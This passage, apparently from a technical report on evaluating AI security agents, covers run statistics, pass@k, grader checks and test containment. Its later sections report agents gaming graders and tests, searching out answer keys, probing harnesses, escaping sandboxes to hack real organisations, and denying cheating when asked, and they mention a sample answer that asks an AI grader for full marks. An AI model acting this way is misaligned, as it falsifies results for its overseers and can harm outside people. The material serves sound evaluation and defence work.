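| Design | Total runs | Standard error | Range around a score of 60% |
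|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one run each | 50 | 0.069 | 46% to 74% |
| 50 tasks, five runs each | 250 | 0.051 | 50% to 70% |
| 250 tasks, one run each | 250 | 0.031 | 54% to 66% |

For the same 250 runs, more tasks give a much narrower range than more repeats. The standard error can't fall below √(0.10/50), or 0.045, however often the team repeats the 50 tasks.

When an evaluation has 250 runs spread over 50 tasks, the safe way to calculate the standard error is to average the runs of each task first, then use the 50 task averages. Treating the runs as 250 separate pieces of evidence gives a standard error of 0.031 instead of 0.051, which makes the score look more precise than it is. Mustahsan and colleagues make this mistake in the first formula they recommend, although they warn against it later in the same paper.

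The advice to prefer tasks over repeats assumes that another task costs nothing to build. A staged intrusion with a checked answer key can take an analyst days, while a run may cost a couple of dollars. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per task is

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B} \times \frac{\text{cost of building a task}}{\text{cost of a run}}}$$

If a task costs $800 to build and a run costs $2, the example agent should get about 24 runs per task, though the gain over five runs is small. A budget of $40,000 buys 49 tasks with five runs each, for a standard error of 0.051, or 47 tasks with 24 runs each, for 0.047. With only one run per task, the standard error would be 0.070. When tasks are this expensive, around five runs is a sensible default. A team with a large public benchmark should use as many of the tasks as it can before repeating any.

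Setting the model's temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeats. Runs still differ, for the reasons described earlier, and the setting can change the ability being tested. When Bjarnason and colleagues lowered DeepSWE-preview's temperature from 1.0 to zero in one scaffold, its average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller adds that a lower temperature can turn tasks that the model sometimes passes into tasks that it always passes or always fails. This moves variance from W into B, where repeats can't average it away.

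### Measuring the two variances

A team can estimate B and W from a pilot of perhaps 20 tasks with five runs each. For each task, it calculates the variance of the results (dividing by k − 1), then averages these variances to get W. To get B, it takes the variance of the 20 task averages and subtracts W/k, because some of the spread between those averages comes from chance variation between runs.

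Mustahsan and colleagues did not subtract W/k. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 questions in the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark that requires research, calculation and the use of files. They report the intraclass correlation, B/(B + W), which is the share of variance due to differences between questions. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, this share fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64. They attribute the fall to regression to the mean and conclude that hard tasks need at least 32 runs. But omitting the subtraction is enough to explain the fall, so a team that subtracts W/k probably needs far fewer runs.

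They also treat a higher intraclass correlation as a sign of a more consistent agent, which can be misleading. On the hardest questions, GPT-5's correlation was 0.629, about double GPT-4o's, and they concluded that GPT-5 was more reliable as well as more accurate. But two runs of the same task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which averages 2W across tasks. By their own figures, two runs of GPT-4o gave the same result about 91% of the time, and two runs of GPT-5 only about 81%. GPT-4o was more consistent because it nearly always failed, with a success rate of 6.6% against GPT-5's 44.2%. The intraclass correlation is useful for planning a test, but W is the better measure for a SOC that wants to know how often an agent's runs will disagree.

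### These tasks, or tasks like them

Whether B belongs in the standard error depends on what the score is for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of tasks, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the tasks that could have been in the set.

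For benchmark accuracy, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, so only W/(nk) remains. The standard error for 50 tasks with five runs each drops from 0.051 to 0.024. The smaller figure suits a SOC that reruns the same 50 tasks every month to see whether its provider has changed the model. A SOC that wants to predict how the agent will handle next year's intrusions needs generalized accuracy and the larger figure. Even that is probably too small, because it assumes the tasks are a random sample of future intrusions. Security teams tend to stage attacks they already know how to stage, and attackers change their methods.

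Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). They analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate every model's ability and every question's difficulty together. In the simplest version,

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - d_i$$

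where p is the chance that model j answers question i correctly, a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The method treats the difficulties as draws from a wider population of questions, so it can estimate how a model would do on questions outside the benchmark. Because it uses what 22 models reveal about each question, its estimates of generalized accuracy were more precise than those from plain averages. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

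The summary also shows that similar average scores can have different sources of variation. The models scored about 83% on each of two sets of BIG-Bench Hard questions, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent from run to run, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logic questions, more of the variation came from differences between runs. A team that wanted a better estimate would need to add more questions to the table set, but could gain more from repeated runs on the logic set.

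On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Designers of security tasks should therefore be careful about labelling tasks "easy" or "hard" without running them. All three benchmarks consist of questions rather than investigations, so Keller and colleagues don't show how well the method works on agents. The method also relies on more assumptions than plain averages do, and a SOC with two agents and 50 tasks can do without it.

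### Why an average is not enough

Two agents can each succeed 60% of the time yet behave very differently in a SOC. One might have a 60% chance of solving each task, while the other always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest. With only one run per task, their scores would look the same.

Two measures distinguish the two agents. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For the first agent, pass^5 is 0.6^5, or 8%, and pass@5 is 1 − 0.4^5, or 99%. For the second agent, both are 60%. The second agent's failures are also much easier to manage. Once the SOC knows which kinds of alert that agent fails on, it can send those to an analyst, whereas the first agent might fail on any kind of alert.

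To estimate these measures for a task with m runs and c successes, Bjarnason and colleagues use

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

and average the results over all tasks. The symbol with m above k stands for the number of ways to pick k runs from m. If an agent passes the two-laptop case in 6 of 10 runs, there are 45 ways to pick two runs. Both succeed in 15 of them, so pass^2 is 33%, and both fail in 6, so pass@2 is 87%.

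Pass^k and pass@k have to be calculated for each task before averaging across tasks. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the SWE-Bench-Verified tasks on average in its own scaffold. Raising that average to the fifth power gives a pass^5 of 0.5%, but the measured figure was 15.5%. The same average gives a pass@5 of 88%, compared with a measured 52.9%. The real agent fell between the two imaginary ones, because it usually solved some tasks and never solved many others. B captures part of this variation, because pass^2 always equals the square of the average plus B. For the example agent with B = 0.10, that is 0.36 + 0.10, or 46%.

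A defender should care about pass@k when a failed run does no damage and something other than the agent can recognise a success. Patching meets both conditions if the team can rerun the attack and test the service, because it can then discard four bad patches and keep the fifth. Writing detection rules can also qualify if there are enough logs to test them on. An investigation usually doesn't, because if five runs produce five different accounts of an intrusion, an analyst has to redo the work to find the right one. Taking a majority vote may add little. If an agent has a 60% chance of giving the right yes-or-no verdict on every alert, the majority of five runs is right only 68% of the time, while pass@5 is 99%.

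Running the agent five times on each alert and escalating if any run reports an attack catches more attacks than a single run, but also raises more false alarms. If each run wrongly escalates 10% of harmless alerts, and the errors are independent, this method will escalate 41% of them. The rate would be lower if the agent tended to misjudge the same harmless alerts on every run, so a SOC should measure it before relying on the method.

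Pass^k is the better measure when the agent acts without review and the same kind of case keeps recurring. If five separate intruders use the same technique in a year, pass^5 estimates the chance that the agent handles all of them correctly. But if one intruder uses the technique on five machines, and a single detection is enough to start the response, pass@5 is closer to what the SOC needs. Both estimates assume that the test runs resemble future cases. Real cases vary more than repeats of one staged task, so neither figure is a forecast of how the agent will perform in practice.

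### Comparing two agents

A buyer usually wants to know which of two agents is better, and can find out with fewer runs if both attempt the same tasks. Suppose agents A and B each run once on 100 tasks. Both pass the same 49 tasks and fail the same 31. Only A passes another 15, and only B passes the remaining 5, so A scores 64% and B scores 54%.

If the buyer treats the scores as two unrelated measurements, the 10-point lead has a standard error of 7 points and a 95% range from −4 to 24, so B might be the better agent. But most of that uncertainty comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, which affect both agents. Miller recommends subtracting one agent's score from the other's on every task and calculating the standard error of the differences. The standard error then falls to 4.4 points and the range becomes 1 to 19, so A is probably better, though perhaps not by much.

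McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, reaches the same conclusion from only the 20 tasks on which the agents differed:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|15-5|-1)^2}{15+5} = 4.05$$

Values above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the agents were equally good. This version of the test needs one result per task. If the agents run each task several times, the buyer can compare their averages on each task instead.

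Miller also gives a formula for planning. To detect a true difference of δ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference between equal agents, the test needs

$$n = \frac{7.85}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{W_A}{k} + \frac{W_B}{k}\right)$$

tasks, where ω² is the variance from task to task of the difference between the agents' success rates. Suppose both agents have the variances in the earlier example, and their success rates have a correlation of 0.5, so that ω² is 0.10. With one run at each of 50 tasks, the buyer can reliably detect only a gap of 24 points. Five runs at each task bring this down to 16 points, and one run at each of 250 tasks brings it down to 11. Many product comparisons turn on smaller gaps than these.

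Repeating runs helps more when comparing agents than when estimating a single score. Pairing results by task removes much of the variance between tasks but not the random variation between runs, which therefore makes up a larger share of the remaining variance.

The requirements are easier to meet if the buyer cares only about the tasks in the test. Across the 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a true difference of 1 point on the full 500-task benchmark takes 36 runs per agent, while 2 points takes nine and 5 points takes two. With 50 tasks and W = 0.14, a SOC would need five runs per agent to detect a 10-point difference and 18 to detect a 5-point one.

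The more agents a buyer compares, the more luck tends to inflate the top score. If ten equally good agents each run once on those 50 tasks, the top one will score about 8 points above the average by luck alone. A buyer should rerun the two or three highest scorers, preferably on new tasks, and use the second set of results to choose between them.

### Tasks from the same attack

All these formulas assume that tasks are independent. Security benchmarks often break this assumption because designers write many tasks about each attack. ExCyTIn-Bench's 589 test questions come from only eight attacks. If an agent misreads how one intruder got in, it may get dozens of related questions wrong.

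Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which treats the groups, rather than the tasks, as independent:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}$$

To get D for group c, the evaluator subtracts the overall average from each task score in the group and adds up the differences. If an agent tends to do well or badly on a whole group, the differences accumulate instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger than the ordinary one.

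When the groups are the same size, the correction multiplies SE² by 1 + (g − 1)r, where g is the number of tasks per group and r is the correlation between scores in the same group. If a SOC builds 50 tasks from five intrusions, ten from each, and r is 0.2, SE² is 2.8 times as large, and the standard error for one run of each task rises from 0.069 to 0.116. The 50 tasks provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. Five intrusions are also too few to estimate r well, so the corrected standard error is itself unreliable. The SOC would learn more from ten new intrusions with one task each than from ten more tasks on each of the original five.

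Variants of a task need the same treatment. Versions of an alert with and without its threat intelligence report come from one intrusion, and so do five different wordings of the alert.

### Whether agents change places between environments

The best agent on one kind of system may not be the best on another. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, splits the variance in scores into parts due to the agent, the environment, and the interaction between them. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford course project by Ho, applied it to cyber agents. Four models each spent 30 minutes attacking a simulated business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. Ho scored them on whether they kept the service running and avoided harm, such as exposing customer records or changing the plant's settings unsafely.

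The model accounted for 75.0% of the variance, the interaction between model and environment for 22.2%, and the environment for 2.8%. From these parts, the theory produces a coefficient for how well the test ranks models, where 1 is perfect:

$$G = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{interaction}}/\text{number of environments}}$$

Where V is the variance due to each part, the formula gives 0.871 for two environments. It would give 0.77 for one and 0.97 for ten, so a designer can use the method to decide how many environments to build. A stricter coefficient, for the scores themselves rather than the ranking, was 0.857.

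These figures rest on only eight runs. Each model attacked each environment once, so the interaction of 22.2% includes an unknown amount of random variation between runs. Most of the interaction comes from one model, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, which averaged about 0.50 for safety on the website and 0.84 at the water plant. It may be consistently less safe on websites, or it may have had one bad run. Ho warns against reading the results as a leaderboard and calls for more environments, but more runs in each environment would be just as useful.

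The project also raises a concern about the validity of safety scores. The two models with the highest scores, Gemini Flash Lite and Qwen3 235B, did little harm because they achieved very little, finding at most one of the 10 or 11 weaknesses in each environment.

### Measuring reliability directly

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton, is the largest study of how consistently agents behave. It defines twelve metrics based on four dimensions of reliability borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from May 2026, on GAIA and on τ-bench, in which an agent handles customers' requests to a simulated airline. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

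| Dimension | Meaning | How the team tested it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent behaves the same way each time | Five identical runs of every task | Low success-or-failure consistency in all models |
| Robustness | The agent copes with changed conditions | Tool faults at a rate of 20%, reformatted data, and five rewordings of each instruction | Faults and new formats did little harm, but rewording hurt some models |
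| Predictability | The agent's confidence matches its results | The agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100 after each task | Confidence was closer to the true success rate in newer models, but on GAIA it was no better at picking out failures |
| Safety | The agent's failures do limited harm | GPT-4o read the records and looked for broken rules | Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

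Their main finding is that accuracy rose substantially over 24 months of model releases while overall reliability improved only a little. The small gain in reliability is partly due to how they calculated the overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Most models already had near-perfect scores for handling faults and new formats, so these scores had little room to improve. A sixth of the consistency score also depends on whether the agent takes its actions in the same order each time, which may not matter to a SOC if the verdicts are right. The separate results for consistency, robustness and predictability are therefore more useful than the overall score.

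Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree and 0.04 if they split three to two. With many runs, the measure equals 1 − 4W. With only five, it overstates consistency, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2 instead of 0. Results from different numbers of runs therefore can't be compared without a correction.

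Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. But a weak model that fails the same tasks every time also scores well on this measure of consistency, an effect they note on GAIA's harder questions. Pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only successes.

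The results on confidence matter most to a SOC that wants its agent to pass difficult alerts to an analyst. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the SOC choose which reports to check. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying their failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With 26 tasks, the study could easily have missed a moderate ability to identify failures. It also used one scaffold per benchmark and no security tasks, so a SOC should repeat the test with its own agent, which takes one extra question at the end of each run.

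In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the team also urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement for evaluations. They objected that the draft guidance treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They are right that running each task once, however many tasks there are, cannot show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or fails at random. But not every decision depends on knowing this. The comment points out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. A SOC that is shortlisting assistants can use its runs to cover more tasks, but one that plans to let an agent close alerts unsupervised also needs to repeat them.

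### Harm that never happened in the test

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. Measuring rare harm also takes far more runs than measuring anything else in this section. If an agent never isolates the wrong server in 100 independent runs, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero, which is clearly wrong. An agent that isolates the wrong server in 3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without making that mistake. In general, N runs without a mistake rule out only mistake rates above about 3/N, at 95% confidence.

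A SOC would need about 3,000 runs without the mistake to show that it happens in fewer than one in 1,000. Repeating the same 50 tasks 60 times would not be enough, because the mistake may only happen in a situation that none of those tasks contains. For actions that could do this much damage, requiring a person's approval takes less work than collecting enough evidence to let the agent act without it.

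## Keeping answers secret, graders sound and agents contained

More runs narrow the range around a score, but they don't correct a test that passes the wrong answers. Let S be the share of runs in which the agent really does the job, a the chance that the grader passes a failed run, and b the chance that it fails a successful one. With enough runs, the measured score settles at

$$M = S(1-b) + (1-S)\,a$$

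Suppose an agent solves 2% of a set of hard intrusions, and a and b are both 5%. The measured score settles at 6.8%, more than three times the true rate, and 72% of the passes are false. A second team with the same grader would also get 6.8%. For an agent that solves 60% of its tasks, the same grader gives 59%, close enough for most purposes. False passes therefore distort scores most on very hard tests, which are also the ones that still separate the best agents.

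### Contamination and grader gaming

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its own records for false passes and published the results in late 2025. In their summary, Hamin and Edelman say that an agent cheats when it solves a task through a gap between what the task should measure and how the designers built it. They divide cheating into solution contamination, in which the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, and grader gaming, in which it exploits a weakness in the automated scoring to earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

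In the case of the two infected laptops, if the agent found the answer key in a folder the designer forgot to remove, its result would be contaminated. If the grader checked only that the agent's list included the right names, an agent could game it by reporting every machine and account in the company.

Neither type requires the agent to know that it is doing anything wrong. CAISI's *Background* explains that a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent. This is a practical choice because an agent's actions are much clearer from a log than its reasons, and the score is equally wrong whether or not the agent knew.

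Contamination can also happen in training, when a model learns the answers. That probably explains how Claude Opus 4.8 earned half the points in the Splunk contest with no access to the logs. Writing new tasks helps with this problem, while cutting off the internet during a run does not. An agent can still find the answer to a new task if someone leaves it in the environment.

### What CAISI found in its logs

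CAISI gave transcripts of past runs to AI reviewers, and people then checked every case of successful cheating that the reviewers reported.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Type | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code they had to fix | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
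| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or added code that only served the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the target server without using the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These shares count only runs that succeeded by cheating, and they are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed some. The runs came from earlier projects with different sets of models, so the table does not reliably show which benchmark is easiest to cheat on.

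The small percentages also don't show how unevenly the cheating was spread across models. On SWE-bench Verified, where five models each ran once on 498 tasks, all five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini and both cases of contamination came from o3. Cheating therefore added about 1 point to o4-mini's score, 0.4 points to o3's and, as far as CAISI could tell, nothing to the other three models' scores. On Cybench, three of the four cases came from GPT-5 and the other came from o3.

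CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common. Every model in one comparison tried to guess the flag on at least one of the 40 Cybench tasks, but none guessed right. Some models edited the tests on SWE-benchVerified, but the harness restores the tests before grading. Without this step, the shares in the table would presumably be higher.

A benchmark can be easy to cheat on even if few agents cheat. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which agents whose instructions encouraged them to exploit the test itself achieved exploitation rates of 100% on benchmarks that included SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. The loopholes already existed, and earlier scores were roughly right only because most agents hadn't used them.

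AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked, including the recent GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview, attempted to cheat in some of its cyber tests. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the test, and probing the harness for the answer. AISI reads the trajectories behind its published results by hand, and to its knowledge, successful cheating has not inflated those results.

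The evidence on whether better models cheat more is mixed. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks a model's training matters more. CAISI cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks, on which more capable models generally cheated more. These findings may be compatible, since a strong model has less need for shortcuts on tasks it can solve. If so, evaluators should expect the most cheating on the hardest tasks, where false passes also distort the score most.

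### Testing the grader before the agent

The 4.8% on CVE-Bench reflects the grader as much as the agents. In that benchmark, an agent proves that it can exploit a known software flaw by causing a particular effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. The grader checked for the effect but not its cause, so GPT-4o passed by overloading one server with meaningless data. An agent that overloaded the server by accident, for instance with a clumsy scan, would also have passed. Several models found loopholes in the same few of the 15 tasks, which suggests that the fault lay in those tasks.

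Faults like this can also lower scores. The defects in Terminal-Bench described earlier, not all of which were in graders, lowered agents' scores by up to 12 points. That is a far bigger effect than any CAISI found from cheating on its public benchmarks, so a team with little time should check its tasks and graders before it looks for cheating.

Abdelnabi and colleagues describe a subtler fault in a hypothetical benchmark. An agent writes a program to look for flaws in some software, and the agent's program crashes. The grader checks only whether something crashed, so it credits the agent with finding a flaw in the software, although the only flaw is in the agent's program.

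The cheapest protection is to give the grader some answers whose correct marks are already known. Running the reference solution, which Harbor requires, covers only one good answer. Bad answers matter at least as much, because without them a grader that passes everything would look perfect. A set for the two-laptop case might look like this:

| Submitted answer | Correct mark | What a wrong mark would reveal |
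|---|---|---|
| The true list of machines and accounts | Pass | The answer key or the script is broken |
| The true list in another order, with full network names | Pass | The script checks the format, not the content |
| An empty report | Fail | The script treats missing output as success |
| The first laptop only | Fail | Incomplete answers pass |
| Every machine and account in the company | Fail | Wrong entries cost nothing |
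| A fluent report that names the wrong account | Fail | An AI grader rewards style |
| A wrong list, with a request to award full marks | Fail | An AI grader obeys text in the work it is marking |

A script gives the same answer the same mark every time, so one trial of each answer is enough. An AI grader needs many more, partly because of the honest errors described earlier. Sixty bad answers are enough to catch a broken grader, but too few to correct a low score. If a team submits 60 bad answers and the grader rejects them all, the 3/N rule means it could still be passing up to 5% of bad answers. If an agent then scores 6.8%, and the grader wrongly fails 5% of good answers, solving the formula for S gives a true success rate anywhere from 2% to about 7%.

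A team will probably not think of every bad answer that an agent could produce. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest giving agents a fixed budget to try to cheat on the test. If the agents haven't broken the test after spending $10,000, say, the team treats it as secure for practical purposes. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't a guarantee. The exercise also has to be repeated when better models arrive, and it needs the containment described below. Designers of a small benchmark would still learn more from spending a few hundred dollars this way than from discussing the grader further.

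Some further checks can stay hidden from the agent. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends extra tests that use different values from those the agent can see. These would expose an agent that had hard-coded the expected values. For a detection rule, the equivalent is a second set of logs with the same attack under different names, along with a day of harmless activity.

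### Reading what the agents did

No set of grader tests is complete, so someone has to read the trajectories. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 of them, many of them dozens of pages long. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take one person about 27 working weeks.

CAISI therefore has AI models do the first reading. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, each reviewer model gets the trajectory, the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. It returns a confidence rating from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the messages that support its finding. Three different models review each run, and CAISI counts a case if their average confidence is at least 5.

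Reviewers that weren't given the intended solution often mistook unusual but honest solutions for cheating, particularly in hacking contests, where designers hide flags in many different ways. CAISI also advises starting with reviewers that report too many suspected cases, because people can discard false alarms but will never see a case that no reviewer reported.

A team doesn't have to write such a tool from scratch. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* points to Inspect Scout, an open-source framework that AISI built with Meridian Labs.

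A search can also miss whole groups of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched roughly 141,000 trajectories for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during a cyber test, and found three. The search had overlooked a set of runs with internet access, so the reviewers never saw them, and one of those runs contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million trajectories, using simple rules to pick out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude read those and found nothing else as serious.

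A SOC with 100 runs can do without most of these measures, but it should read every run that passed, since any false pass will be among them. In the invented run record above, the 58 passing runs would take 10 to 15 hours to read. A sample is a poor substitute when cheating is rare. If 2 of the 58 passes were false, a random sample of 20 would miss both 43% of the time. A few failed runs are also worth reading, because they may show a broken tool or a refusal.

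Asking the agent whether it cheated is much quicker but unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the attempts either.

### Rules the agent can follow

Some of the models in AISI's experiments may have misunderstood what they were allowed to do. CAISI found that its own rules were partly to blame. Its CVE-Bench instructions did not require the agent to use the named flaw, so crashing the server by other means broke no stated rule. They also barred the agent from looking up details on the internet, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do.

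The new instructions allow the agent to download the source code but forbid it to look up analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. They also state that an agent that causes the effect in any other way will fail. The clearer rules also led the AI reviewers to raise fewer false alarms.

A rule that is too strict stops an agent from working as it would in a real job, so the score understates its ability. If a rule isn't enforced, agents that obey it are at a disadvantage to those that break it. AISI saw models reason about whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway, so the harness or a reviewer has to check every run against the rules and fail any that break them.

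Making the forbidden action impossible is more reliable. CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline. In its cyber tests, it lets agents install software packages and reach a short list of approved sites, because it had seen them legitimately use documentation and reference databases. Defensive agents similarly need threat intelligence, which is a good reason to give them saved replies, as recommended earlier, rather than access to the live internet.

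### Publishing a test or hiding it

Publishing a benchmark makes it reproducible, but it is also the main way answers reach models. Outsiders were able to find CyberSOCEval's marking error because the benchmark had been released. SWE-bench publishes the trajectories behind its leaderboard, so when users discovered that agents could read future fixes in a project's history, anyone could check which scores this had affected. But according to CAISI, the testing company Scale AI found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

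Public security tests also go out of date. Abdelnabi and colleagues recall that researchers kept using intrusion detection data from the 1990s for over a decade, although it was obsolete within two years of its release. They propose treating a benchmark like a consumer price index and updating its basket of tasks as attacks and systems change. They also suspect that models can improve on such tests by learning their usual format, without seeing the particular tasks. If they are right, replacing the tasks but keeping the format would not fully solve the problem.

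New tasks make scores from different years hard to compare, since a lower score may mean a worse agent or harder tasks. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping some tasks fixed while adding new ones. AI agents could write the new tasks cheaply, but the test will miss any weaknesses that the agent writing the tasks shares with the agents being tested.

Many teams publish some tasks and hide the rest. Outsiders can inspect the public tasks to see how the test works, and a much higher score on them than on the hidden ones suggests contamination. But this comparison is weak for small benchmarks. If a team splits 50 tasks into two halves and runs the example agent from the last section five times on each task, chance and differences in difficulty can easily produce a 20-point gap between the halves. Comparing several agents helps, because if one is far ahead of the others on the public half but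 not on the hidden half, differences in difficulty are a less likely explanation.

Another precaution is the canary, a random value that an honest agent has no reason to see. Designers have long put canaries in public datasets, because a model that reproduces one must have trained on the data. Abdelnabi and colleagues want them in test environments too. In the two-laptop case, a designer could leave a false answer key outside the folders that the agent needs, naming a laptop that doesn't exist. An agent that reports this laptop has read the file, and its score shouldn't count. A canary takes almost no effort to add, but it catches only agents that repeat what they found.

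Hidden tasks also become less secret with use. A SOC that tests a hosted model sends the text of its tasks to the provider in every run. The SOC should keep the answer key on its own machines, and its contract should bar the provider from training on the task text.

### Hidden data in one place

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which began in July 2026, offers a way round this last problem. Under the road map (NIST, 2026), a data provider submits a dataset that nobody else can get and a task for the models. Model providers submit models, and NIST runs them in a closed environment, scores them all the same way, and publishes the results with measures of uncertainty. Developers never see the test data, so they can't train on it. NIST also intends to accept data that its owners don't want to release, which could suit a bank with logs from a real intrusion.

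AITE is at an early stage, having launched with three tests and results from a single model. Its first tasks involve analysing images and other data, not agent work. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in video. NIST warns that scores on these tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data.

To extend this arrangement to defensive agents, NIST would have to run laptops, log databases and perhaps an attacker, in addition to storing the data securely. It would also have to accept scaffolds as well as models. Many commercial agents run only on their vendors' servers, so either the vendors would have to give NIST their software or NIST would have to send them the hidden data.

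When a central host keeps answer keys secret, outsiders also have to trust keys they can't examine, and hidden keys presumably contain about as many mistakes as public ones. NIST could reduce this risk by letting a few independent reviewers check the keys and by publishing old tasks once they are retired, so that anyone can judge their quality. A developer can also tune a model to a hidden test by submitting many versions and adjusting it based on the scores alone, so a central host should limit how often each developer may submit.

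### Keeping the agent inside the test

An agent may look for shortcuts outside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cyber benchmark in an isolated research environment, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. According to Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026), OpenAI's models gained access to the internet and identified Hugging Face as a likely source of information about the benchmark. The event, which led to a security incident at a real company, was both a containment failure and an attempt at contamination.

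*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and others also said their models had left test environments and hacked real organisations or websites that summer. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An entry such as "no internet" in a run record should therefore give the result of an attempt to connect from inside the environment, not just the designer's intention.

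Mistakes in the task can add to the danger. AISI ran a cyber task that had no solution because of a configuration error. The model kept looking for one, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off an alert but did no damage. Running a reference solution first would have exposed the error, so this check protects other people's systems as well as the accuracy of the score.

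In a later and worse AISI incident, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people who had nothing to do with the task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time, and reconsidered its test design before resuming most of the tests around the start of October.

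All these tests measured attack skills. A defensive agent that only queries recorded logs poses much less risk, and may need no containment beyond a database with no internet access. Live defence is riskier because the defender has administrator rights, the test often includes an AI attacker, and the grader may rerun a real attack to check a patch.

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for such tests. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", the term that the US government now prefers. NSA (2026) also recommends the practices to network defenders. The technical ones translate fairly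 directly into a live version of the two-laptop case:

| Practice | In the two-laptop case | Effect on the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent only the access it needs | It can isolate the test laptops but has no password for the company's real EDR system | The test can't show how the agent would use wider powers |
| Use single-use machines and limit contact between agents | The harness deletes every machine after each run | Each run starts from the same state |
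| State the scope and the rules | The instructions list the machines that the agent may change | Reviewers can identify violations more easily |
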